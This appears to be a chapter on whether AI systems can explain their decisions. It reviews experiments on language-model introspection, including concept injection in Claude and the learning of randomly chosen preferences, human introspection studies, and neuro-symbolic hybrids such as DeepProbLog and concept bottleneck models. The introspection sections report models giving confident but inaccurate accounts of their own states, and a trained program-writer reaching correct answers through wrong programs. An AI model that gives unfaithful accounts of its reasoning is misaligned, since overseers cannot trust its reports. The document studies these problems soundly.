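Predicting an answer is different from knowing what decided it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got closer to reasons by giving models preferences that the researchers had chosen at random. They invented 100 tasks in which the model made choices for a character, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a hidden weight between −100 and +100. The character chose the option with the larger value of

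Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's score on it. To take a case with two attributes and invented numbers, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +80 and natural light a weight of −30. A flat with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 72 − 24 = 48, and one with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 gets 32 − 3 = 29, so he takes the first, despite the light.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best fitted those choices. In separate conversations that contained no choices, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be a perfect match.

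| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model, which never learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. When the models chose for new characters according to their own preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

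Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But the fine-tuning may have taught them to choose dark flats with high ceilings for Macbeth and, separately, to describe him as liking them, without the description depending on whatever produces the choice. Plunkett and colleagues recognise this and don't claim that the models introspect. They also didn't test whether a second model could learn the weights equally well from the choices. The logistic regression used only the choices, as an outside observer would, and its estimates were good enough to serve as the standard for judging the models' reports.

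In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how parts of their activity affect their outputs, and which input words influenced an answer. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a different model may just be worse at interpreting unfamiliar activity. The researchers also used the output of existing interpretability tools as the correct explanations, so a model trained this way can learn the tools' mistakes.

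### Injecting a concept

A more direct way to test whether a report depends on an internal state is to change the state. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and tried to rule out correct answers that didn't depend on introspection. Suppose an experimenter stimulates units that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the stimulation makes that word more likely. If it has already written several sentences about love, it can infer the answer from them. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and counted a success only if it said so before mentioning the concept.

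To get a pattern for "dust", he recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its network, and added the pattern to its activity while it answered. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that called for a "no", so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the detections.

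In most trials, the model failed. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied in one reply that there was any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Even successful replies included details that the experiment could not confirm, such as a claim that the thought felt unusually intense.

Another experiment was more like asking about a decision. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the text as though Claude had written it, then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally answered that the word was an accident. But when he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before that point, Claude answered that the word was intentional. So its answer depended partly on its network's earlier activity, not only on the text. This is causal evidence for a kind of access that the hint tests can't detect, although the setup was very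 unnatural.

Later work has made the detection results look less impressive. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Ely Hahami and colleagues in which injections did bias models towards saying "yes". It also cites Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying what it was.

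Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and asked it which one instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They also trained a simple probe to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model scored 11.1 per cent, the same as guessing. By the end of training, the model scored 89.6 per cent. But even before any training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time.

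The disturbance in these tests was four times the typical size of the network's activity. It apparently leaves such an obvious mark that even an untrained network carries some trace of it. A model that learns to report the mark may therefore have very little other access to its own workings. Rubin and colleagues say that their results don't rule out introspection. Their criticism applies more to detecting a disturbance than to naming "dust", because a trace can show where something happened without showing what it was.

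### What a model can put into words

If a model can report some of its internal states, it helps to know which ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Claude's activity for patterns that make it ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. They did this by averaging over many contexts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

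Here h is the network's activity at a middle layer, and h_final is its activity at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would change h_final. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to find out what each pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say in general, rather than in one context. They could then translate the activity at any layer into a list of words.

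When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was high on the list before it answered. They swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and Claude said "Rugby". This isn't very surprising, since they had selected the patterns for their effect on words. In a more informative experiment, they split the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of these patterns and the rest. The patterns accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. The contrast was similar when they injected each part into the model and asked it about injected thoughts.

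So the network seems unable to report most of what it represents about a concept, even though it may use that information. In one test, Claude continued a passage about past events in the correct tense, but the word "past" appeared on the list only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The network used the tense in both cases, but had it in a reportable form only when asked about it. If a user later asked why Claude had written "walked", Claude might give a true answer that it had worked out by rereading the passage.

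Networks do seem able to report some of their intermediate steps. While Claude copied an unrelated sentence and silently evaluated 3² − 2, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the list. Unlike Haiku when it added 36 and 59, Claude could probably have described its calculation truthfully, though it wasn't asked to in the experiment.

The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. The paper's title draws a comparison with a neuroscience theory that a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain, including the parts that produce speech. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*. They note that the report was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they discussed it with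 Lindsey, so their commentary is more like a review than an independent replication.

### How well people explain their choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

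Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment that works like the test with two models. Students judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers had varied details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then rated how much each detail had affected their judgement. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, estimated how much such details would affect them, and gave similar ratings. For most judgements, neither group's ratings correlated much with the details' real effects. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, both groups rated the effects accurately. The students had probably relied on the same common theories as the outsiders about what influences people, rather than on any special access to their own minds.

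The stocking study is less conclusive than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that position probably affected the choice only indirectly, through the order in which people compared the stockings. A shopper who said the last pair felt softer may have been right about the immediate cause of her choice, even though she didn't know why it felt softer.

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed about 13 per cent of the switches at the time, or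 at most 26 per cent if we include people who said later that they had suspected something. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

This effect is called choice blindness. It resembles Claude's acceptance of "bread", except that Lindsey had to change the model's earlier activity to make it accept the word, while Johansson and colleagues changed only the photograph. The tasks are too different to show that Claude is better at this than people.

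People do better on some other tasks. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Morris and colleagues in which the weights people reported for different attributes correlated at about 0.80 with the weights that guided their choices. That is the highest figure Plunkett's group knows of for people, and it's only slightly above the 0.74 and 0.75 of the group's trained models. People may know fairly well that they care more about rent than about ceiling height, even if they are poor at noticing how an item's position on a shelf affects them.

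### Bengio, Norvig and Ferrucci

Before AlphaGo was famous, someone at an IBM conference asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, how a system such as IBM's Watson could tell a doctor why it had chosen an answer. According to a transcript on VoiceTube, he replied that people can explain their choices only sometimes, and that we trust people mostly because they usually do the right thing. He thought any explanation of a network would be an approximation, because the real reason lies in millions of computations.

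IBM's *Live Blogging from the Cognitive Colloquium* summarises another of Bengio's remarks as a prediction that machines would at some point "talk back in English about what's going on inside". The blog is undated, but Meetup's *Third Annual IBM Research Cognitive Colloquium* (2015), an invitation to an event with matching speakers and sessions, gives 13 October 2015. DeepMind announced AlphaGo more than three months later, so Bengio wasn't responding to the complaints about it. Booch spoke on a panel about robots at the conference the same day.

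In the transcript, Bengio describes a fairly modest goal of building networks that could both process images and produce sentences, so that people could ask a network what it saw in a picture and get a sense of why it was making mistakes. That would be useful, but a network's description of a picture can be correct without identifying which parts of the picture determined its decision. Machines now produce fluent accounts of what goes on inside them, as he predicted, but the experiments above give little reason to accept those accounts without checking them.

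According to Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like*, Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, made a stronger argument in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017: people shouldn't expect intelligent computers to explain their thinking, because people themselves aren't very good at giving the true reasons for their decisions. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team that built Watson for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, disagreed. "I need an explanation," he told Axios. He wanted to be able to critique it, and didn't want to gamble on a computer's answer without knowing its rationale.

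### Whether human failures excuse machines

Norvig's comparison doesn't weaken the claim, attributed to Booch, that a system such as AlphaGo can't reason about why it chose a move. If a Go professional can't say why a move is right either, then neither player can explain it. The comparison counts slightly more against the claim that no neural network could ever report its reasons without explicit logic, because a brain is also a network that learns, and people can sometimes report quite accurately what guides their choices. But brains and artificial networks differ so much that the experiments on models are better evidence. These show that some reports depend on internal states, though nobody has yet shown that a model can reliably identify what determined its ordinary answers.

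The comparison weakens the argument that machines should explain their decisions because human experts can give the true reasons for theirs. Ferrucci's demand doesn't depend on that argument. A surgeon may be wrong about what first made her think of an operation, but her patient can still ask another surgeon whether the reasons she gives are good. For that, the patient needs a justification that others can check, and it doesn't matter much whether it describes how the surgeon reached her decision. A separate program could supply such a justification for a network's answer, so Ferrucci could get what he wants even if the network can't introspect.

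Sometimes the true cause of a decision does matter, for instance when an applicant suspects that a lender turned them down because of their surname. People's failure to explain their own decisions accurately doesn't excuse the same failure in networks here either, because people have never had to rely on a loan officer's explanation. They can compare how the officer treated other applicants. With a network, an investigator can also submit the same application a thousand times with only the surname changed, which wouldn't work with an officer who remembers the first one. It is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence about a network's decisions than about a person's, even if the network's own explanations are no more reliable.

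## Hybrids in which networks perceive and logic decides

Investigators can test a network from outside by changing its input and seeing how its output changes. Supporters of hybrids hope to avoid much of this work by building programs that decide in steps people can read.

### Booch's proposal

In his 2018 talk, Booch came to hybrids by criticizing AI systems that ignore what happened earlier. He compared AlphaGo to someone who has learned to play a racing game from single frames, without needing to know what came before. He used driving to show the limits of this approach. A person who passes children carrying balls becomes alert because a child might run into the road, but most self-driving cars, he said, respond only to what is ahead of them at that moment.

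AlphaGo fits this description only roughly. Its policy network received some history, because the input grids included the age of each stone. AlphaGo Zero instead received the last eight positions, which helped it apply the rule against repeating positions. AlphaGo also kept the useful part of its search tree from one turn to the next. But none of this is much like remembering the children.

His alternative was Self, a system in which many small programs, or agents, cooperate through a blackboard, which is a shared store of provisional findings. Each agent checks the blackboard for entries it can use and adds its own findings, and the agents never call each other directly. He took the blackboard from Hearsay, a speech recognition project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. In Hearsay, one agent could propose a word to fit some sounds, and another could lower that word's score because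 it made no sense after the previous word.

Suppose a robot in a care home works this way:

1. A vision network posts that someone is on the floor, with 90 per cent confidence.
2. A memory agent finds an entry from a minute earlier, when the same person was sitting in a chair.
3. A rule combines the two entries and posts a possible fall.
4. A planning agent responds by having the robot ask whether the person is hurt.

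If every entry records which earlier entries it came from, a nurse can trace the robot's question to the entry about a possible fall, and from there to the entries about the chair and the floor. The old entries also provide the history that Booch found missing. But the trace ends at the vision network's entry, which gives a statement and a confidence and doesn't explain how the network arrived at either.

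Booch said his team had used the design to build social robots, avatars and "social spaces". In the abstract of another talk, *What is the Self?*, he imagined putting IBM's Watson into a robot, an avatar or the walls of an operating room. He recommended Self as a way to combine components, but did not claim it could explain its decisions.

Booch described hybrids in general as having networks at the edge and symbolic parts that make the decisions. He argued that the brain, too, uses far more neurons to process signals such as sight and sound than to make decisions. That is a reason to expect perception to need most of the machinery, but it gives little reason to use symbols for the rest, since the parts of the brain that decide are also made of neurons. He still supported neuro-symbolic designs in 2024.

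### Where the readable part sits

Henry Kautz sorted hybrids into five kinds in a 2020 lecture, which *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises:

- Symbols go in and symbols come out, but a network does everything in between. A language model that turns English words into French ones is an example.
- A symbolic problem solver calls on a network for part of the work. Kautz put AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the self-driving cars of the time here.
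- Symbolic rules produce the examples from which a network learns, so that the rules end up in its weights.
- A network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a symbolic reasoner.
- A network has a symbolic reasoner inside it and calls on it when needed.

Booch's proposal belongs to the fourth kind, in which the network gives the reasoner statements such as "object 3 is a cube". A person can understand such a statement and often check it. For explanation, this is the important difference from AlphaGo, whose value network gave the search only a number.

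Brandon Colelough, a researcher at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that symbolic AI isn't a "black box", because people can understand it. In a hybrid, this is true only of the symbolic part, and hybrids differ a lot in how much of the decision that part makes.

### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that joins neural networks to logic. The language extends ProbLog, an older one in which facts have probabilities. For example, a ProbLog program might give a burglary a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, with a rule that either one sets off an alarm. If the neighbour Mary has a 0.5 chance of hearing the alarm and calls whenever she does, the program calculates that she will call with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. In ProbLog the probabilities of facts are numbers written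 in the program, but DeepProbLog also lets a network compute them from an image or a piece of text.

The standard demonstration uses pairs of images of handwritten digits. The program must give their sum, and it contains one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The network computes only "digit", taking one image and returning a probability for each digit from 0 to 9.

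Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second image a 0.9 probability of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 0. The program multiplies the probabilities for each pair of digits.

| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
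| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Two of the combinations give 8, so a sum of 8 has probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The combination 3 + 5 accounts for 97 per cent of that probability (0.72 / 0.74).

The training data contain only pairs of images and their correct sums. Nobody tells the network which digit any image shows. If the correct sum for this pair is 8, then 3 and 13 are out, and 97.3 per cent of what remains comes from reading the first image as a 3. Training therefore pushes the network's 0.8 towards 0.973. For digit i in the first image, the push on the network's score (the number that it then converts into a probability) is proportional to

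P(i | sum is 8) − P(i)

For the first image, the push is 0.973 − 0.8 = +0.173 for the digit 3 and 0.027 − 0.2 = −0.173 for the digit 8. For the second image, it is +0.073 for the 5 and −0.073 for the 0. The logic calculates how the answer depends on the network's ten probabilities, and ordinary training methods then compute how to change the weights.

At first, the network gives every digit about the same probability. It learns little from a sum of 8, because nine pairs of digits add up to 8. It learns more from sums of 0 and 18, because only 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 give them. Once the network can recognise a 0, it can learn what a 4 looks like from a pair that contains a 0 and has the sum 4. With enough pairs, the network can get every sum right only by naming every digit correctly, since two images of the same digit must add up to twice that digit. Other rules are less restrictive, so a network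 can satisfy them with symbols that don't have the intended meaning.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that had to choose one of the 19 possible sums directly from the two images. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. They then changed the rule so that it combined rows of digits into longer numbers, and the program could add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits. It was somewhat less accurate on the longer numbers because it had more digits to get wrong. The ordinary network could not do this task, since its design allowed only two images and 19 answers.

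### What the proof explains

Anyone who asks why the answer is 8 can get the rule, the two readings, and the share that 3 + 5 contributed. Like MYCIN's explanations, this one is faithful because the program gets its answer from these readings and this rule. Changing the second image's reading to 6 changes the answer to 9.

If the person then asks why the program took the first image for a 3, the program cannot answer. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic and the network as each "treating the other as a black box". The logic receives ten probabilities and has no access to the network's weights or even the image's pixels. To find the reason, an investigator would need a saliency map or a trace of the network's circuits, and both have their usual problems.

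People don't need to know how the network recognised a digit, because they can look at the image and see whether it is a 3. A hybrid's explanation therefore reduces a claim that is hard to check, such as "the sum of these forty images is 187", to many claims that are easy to check. The explanation is much less useful when the image is a scan and the network's symbol is "early tumour", because the doctor may be no better than the network at seeing a tumour, and that recognition is what she wanted explained.

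What a hybrid can explain also depends on which part of the task the logic covers. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog short arithmetic word problems, each containing three numbers. One such problem might read "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 eggs and breaks 2". Networks read the text and choose the order of the numbers, an operation for the first two, whether to swap the result with the third number, and a second operation. The logic then does the arithmetic. The program got 96 to 97 per cent of the problems right, and it could show its working for this example as 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 2 = 10. But a child who didn't understand the problem would ask why to multiply, and a network made that choice. As in AlphaGo's search, the rules cover the part of the task that least needs explaining.

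### Answering questions by running a program

In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a hybrid for visual question answering (VQA) in which logic handles much more of the task. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions such as "How many metal things are left of the red cube?"

In their system, a pair of networks called the scene parser finds the objects in the picture and lists each object's shape, colour, material, size and position in a table. Another network, the question parser, translates the question into a short program, and ordinary Python code runs that program on the table. Here is an invented scene, without the sizes and with positions numbered from left to right.

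| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cube | red | rubber | 7 |
| B | sphere | blue | metal | 2 |
| C | cylinder | green | metal | 5 |
| D | cylinder | grey | metal | 9 |

The program for the question about metal things runs like this:

1. Start with the whole scene: A, B, C, D.
2. Keep what is red: A.
3. Keep the cubes: A.
4. Check that exactly one object remains.
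5. Find everything to the left of it: B, C.
6. Keep what is metal: B, C.
7. Count: 2.

A person who doubts the answer can check the table and the program for errors. If the system had missed the sphere, object B would be absent from the table. If it had misunderstood the question, the program would contain the wrong step, such as "right" instead of "left". Yi and colleagues point out that the table for a picture takes up less than 100 bytes, while earlier systems had to store at least 20,000. Unlike a saliency map, the table is guaranteed to contain everything about the picture that the program used, and a person can print it and read it.

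The scene parser learned from 4,000 pictures with every object labelled. The question parser first trained on 270 questions paired with their correct programs. It then trained on many more questions paired only with their answers, and was rewarded whenever its program produced the correct answer. The system answered 99.8 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people.

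Rewarding only the answer is risky because a wrong program can produce the right answer by luck. If the picture contained only two metal things, both to the left of the cube, a program that counted all metal things would also give 2. Yi and colleagues found that an earlier system, which wrote programs but used a network to execute them, tended to write long, wrong programs that led to correct answers. After training on 9,000 example programs, it wrote the correct program only half the time. Their own system almost always wrote the correct program after training on that many examples, and did so 88 per cent of the time with 500. So some of its explanations would have been accurate records of what the system did, but wrong about what the question meant.

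The program can also fail to run, for instance if one step produces a number and the next expects a list of objects. The system then picks at random from the possible answers. A faithful explanation would have to include this random choice, and an accurate log would show it clearly, whereas a network gives no such sign when its answer is a guess.

Neither translation can be inspected. The trace doesn't show why the question parser chose "left", or why the scene parser called something a cube. In one experiment, this hid a serious fault. Yi and colleagues trained the system on pictures in which all the cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow and all the cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan, then tested it on pictures with the colours swapped. Its accuracy fell from 99.8 to 63.9 per cent, below that of every purely neural system in the comparison. The scene parser had learned to tell shapes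 by their colours, so it entered a red cube in the table as a red cylinder, and the program applied its logic correctly to the wrong entry.

Separating the system into parts made the fault easy to find and repair. The researchers gave the shape network greyscale pictures so that it couldn't use colour. Accuracy on the reversed colours rose to 98.4 per cent, and the rest of the system needed no retraining. With a single large network, they could have seen that it was failing on the new colours, but it would have been harder to tell which part of its work had gone wrong.

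The pictures in CLEVR contain very few kinds of object, and a computer generated the questions from 90 templates. On questions that people wrote about the same pictures, accuracy was at most 67.8 per cent. The Python code can carry out only the operations that someone has programmed, such as counting, comparing sizes or finding what is behind an object. If a person asks which object looks most likely to roll away, no combination of those operations can express the question. The expert systems of the 1980s had the same problem, though in these hybrids people need to write only the operations by hand, not the facts.

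The team also tried scenes from the video game Minecraft, with wolves, pigs and trees. Most of the remaining errors there came from perception rather than logic, because some objects were largely hidden behind others.

### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who grades arthritis from an X-ray of a knee looks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow gap in the joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made networks go through the same signs. The first part of the model takes the image and predicts a value for each concept on a list that people have drawn up. The second part receives only these values and predicts the answer. If g is the first part and f the second, then

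concepts = g(image), answer = f(concepts)

The knee task used ten concepts, and the answer was a grade from 0 to 3. In a second task, the model had to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. People had to label the concepts for the training images, which is expensive, but the trained model needs only the image.

Since the answer depends only on the concepts, a person can change one and see what happens. Take a simplified model with two concepts and invented weights:

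grade = 0.3 + 0.8 × (bone spur) + 1.2 × (narrow gap)

The first part gives 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.8 for a narrow gap, so the grade is 0.3 + 0.72 + 0.96 = 1.98. The radiologist sees from the X-ray that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes 0.9 to 0, and the grade falls to 1.26. She has corrected the answer without needing to know anything about the network, and has also learned that the spur contributed 0.72 to the original grade.

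Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the concept values that radiologists had recorded for the test images. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grades from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this. The bird results are better than real use would produce, because the simulation assumed that people identify every concept correctly and that all birds of one species look alike.

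The models were also fairly accurate without corrections. The table gives the typical size of the error in the knee grades and the share of birds each model got wrong.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Concept model, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Concept model, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0 |

Using concepts reduced accuracy in the bird task but not in the knee task, probably because doctors already define the knee grade by those signs. The models whose parts learned separately benefited most from corrections, because their second part had learned from correct concept values, which are what a correction supplies.

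When both parts learn together, a setting λ determines how much the concepts matter compared with the answer:

total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

With λ at 0.01 in the knee task, the model's concepts drifted away from the real ones, and replacing them with the correct values made the grades slightly worse. A model can therefore have the right structure and still do worse when its concepts are corrected. Corrections also helped less when the second part was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small network, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

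A person can inspect the list of concept values and, more or less, the step from the concepts to the answer, though that step isn't logic in the strict sense. For the birds, it was a weighted sum with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, each of which a person can look up. For the knees, it was a small three-layer network, which nobody can simply read. But it had only ten inputs, all named, so an investigator can learn a great deal by trying different values.

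A relationship that holds in the model may not hold in patients, as with the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model could use swelling to predict the grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

We still can't see how a concept model gets from the image to the concepts, but it does seem to help that people chose the concepts in advance. When Koh and colleagues used simple probes to look for the same concepts in an ordinary network, much as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, the probes got about 9 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the concept models. In another experiment, they pasted each species onto one type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then got 63 per cent of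 the birds wrong and the concept models 48 to 50 per cent, so the concept models relied less on the background but still relied on it.

Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, is more pessimistic. He applied interpretability tools to the trained models and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Such tools can mislead, so this is not conclusive, but the bird labels make the result easy to believe. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so a crow had the label "black wings" even in a photograph that didn't show its wings. A network could learn to recognise the crow by its beak and then report black wings. The explanation "it has black wings, so it is a crow" would be faithful to the second step, from concepts to species, but the network would have inferred the black wings from already recognising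 a crow.

### Larger systems since 2025

More recent work has made these designs easier to build and faster to run. DeepProbLog has to consider every way to reach an answer, and the number of ways can grow quickly. Ten pairs of one-digit numbers add up to 9, but 1,000 pairs of numbers with up to three digits add up to 999, and a million pairs with up to six digits add up to 999,999. According to *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), DeepProbLog writes all these alternatives into one logical formula before it calculates the probability. The paper proposes an exact method that avoids writing out the formula. It uses a procedure called an oracle to check whether the readings of the images considered so far already settle the question. For example, if the first image is a 9, the sum can't be 8, so the program can skip every reading of the second image.

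This saves computing time, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter. With a million possible combinations, a person can realistically read only the most probable one. That was enough when 3 + 5 accounted for 97 per cent of the answer's probability. If the best combination accounted for only 5 per cent, an explanation giving just that one would be accurate but would leave out nearly all the combinations that contributed to the answer.

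With concept models, the main expense is labelling. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes ways to avoid building them from scratch, including a 2023 method that converts one layer of an ordinary trained network into a list of concepts, using a fairly small set of labelled examples. It also describes models that reduce the number of corrections a person has to make, by allowing for concepts that tend to occur together. They treat the concepts' scores as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, in which each pair of scores has a correlation. If two scores vary by the same amount and have correlation ρ, then changing the first also changes the model's best estimate of the second:

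new second score = old second score + ρ × (change in first score)

Suppose the score for a bone spur is 2, the score for a narrow gap is 1.5, and ρ is 0.6. The radiologist changes the first score to −2. The second becomes 1.5 + 0.6 × (−4) = −0.9, so a narrow gap is now unlikely according to the model, although she changed only the spur score. This helps if the network misread the whole X-ray, but it could introduce a new mistake if she was only correcting for a flaw in the image that looked like a spur. She would need to see that the second score had changed, and why.

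Many of these models still have no natural way to enter a correction, because the second part often works with raw scores, on which "yes" has no fixed value. In the bird task, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's scores across the training images for "yes" and the 5th for "no". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same procedure as current practice. Raw scores can also carry information beyond the named concept. Some models avoid raw scores by passing on only a yes or a no, chosen at random according to the predicted probability.

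Robots are closer to what Booch had in mind. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a comparison by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang and colleagues between a hybrid and vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In a task with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the best network 34 per cent. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen in training, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and the networks never completed the task. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy. Marcus, who has argued for hybrids for many years, presents the results as a vindication, but a task with a few blocks and fixed rules suits a symbolic planner unusually well. By 2025 Amazon was also applying neuro-symbolic methods to its Vulcan warehouse robots and its shopping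 assistant, Rufus, mainly to make them more accurate.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a 2026 conference paper, Vaishak Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" with numerous ways to build a hybrid. They argue that making networks larger won't be enough, largely because networks reason unreliably. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether hybrids explain their decisions better. A robot that stacks blocks correctly 95 per cent of the time may have an excellent plan that anyone can read. But if it drops a block because its camera network mistook a shadow for an edge, the plan will contain the false statement that the block was there and not the mistake that produced it.

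## Hybrids in which a language model hands the reasoning to a solver or proof checker

The hybrid that answered questions about coloured blocks relied on a question parser that could do only that task. Language models can translate almost any text into logic or code, so since 2023 researchers have built hybrids in which a language model translates the text and a separate program does the reasoning. The program's derivation then serves as the explanation.

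### From a question to a derivation

Liangming Pan and colleagues set out the basic pipeline in *Logic-LM* (2023):

1. A language model translates the problem and the question into a symbolic language.
2. A solver, which is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules of inference, derives the answer.
3. A language model or a set of hand-written rules translates the answer back into English.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes such systems as a chain of functions:

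answer = T_out( Solve( T_in(problem) ) )

Only Solve has a guarantee, which is that every step follows from the formulas it receives. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. The derivation shows how the solver got its answer even when the translation is wrong, so in one sense their condition is too cautious. But with a wrong translation, the person who asked the question gets a faithful account of how the system solved a different problem.

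Theo Olausson and colleagues built a similar system, *LINC* (2023), around a theorem prover for first-order logic, which can express statements about "every" and "some". To test a claim, such a prover can assume the claim is false and look for a contradiction with the premises. If it finds one, the claim is true. If assuming the claim is true leads to a contradiction, the claim is false. If neither assumption leads to a contradiction, the premises don't settle the question.

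Sometimes the language model must also supply the premises. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses the question "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" One model generates relevant premises, another translates them into the logic language Clingo, and the Clingo solver gives the answer. The premises might be that Leonardo died in 1519, that Pollock was born in 1912, and that nobody can train a person born after their own death. The solver cannot check the dates, and the derivation would still be valid if the model had supplied the wrong ones.

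### A valid derivation from the wrong premise

Suppose someone gives such a system the sentences "Only members may enter" and "Ana is a member" and asks whether Ana may enter. The table compares two translations of the first sentence. In the formulas, ∀x means "for every person x", and the arrow means "if … then".

| | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Everyone who may enter is a member | Every member may enter |
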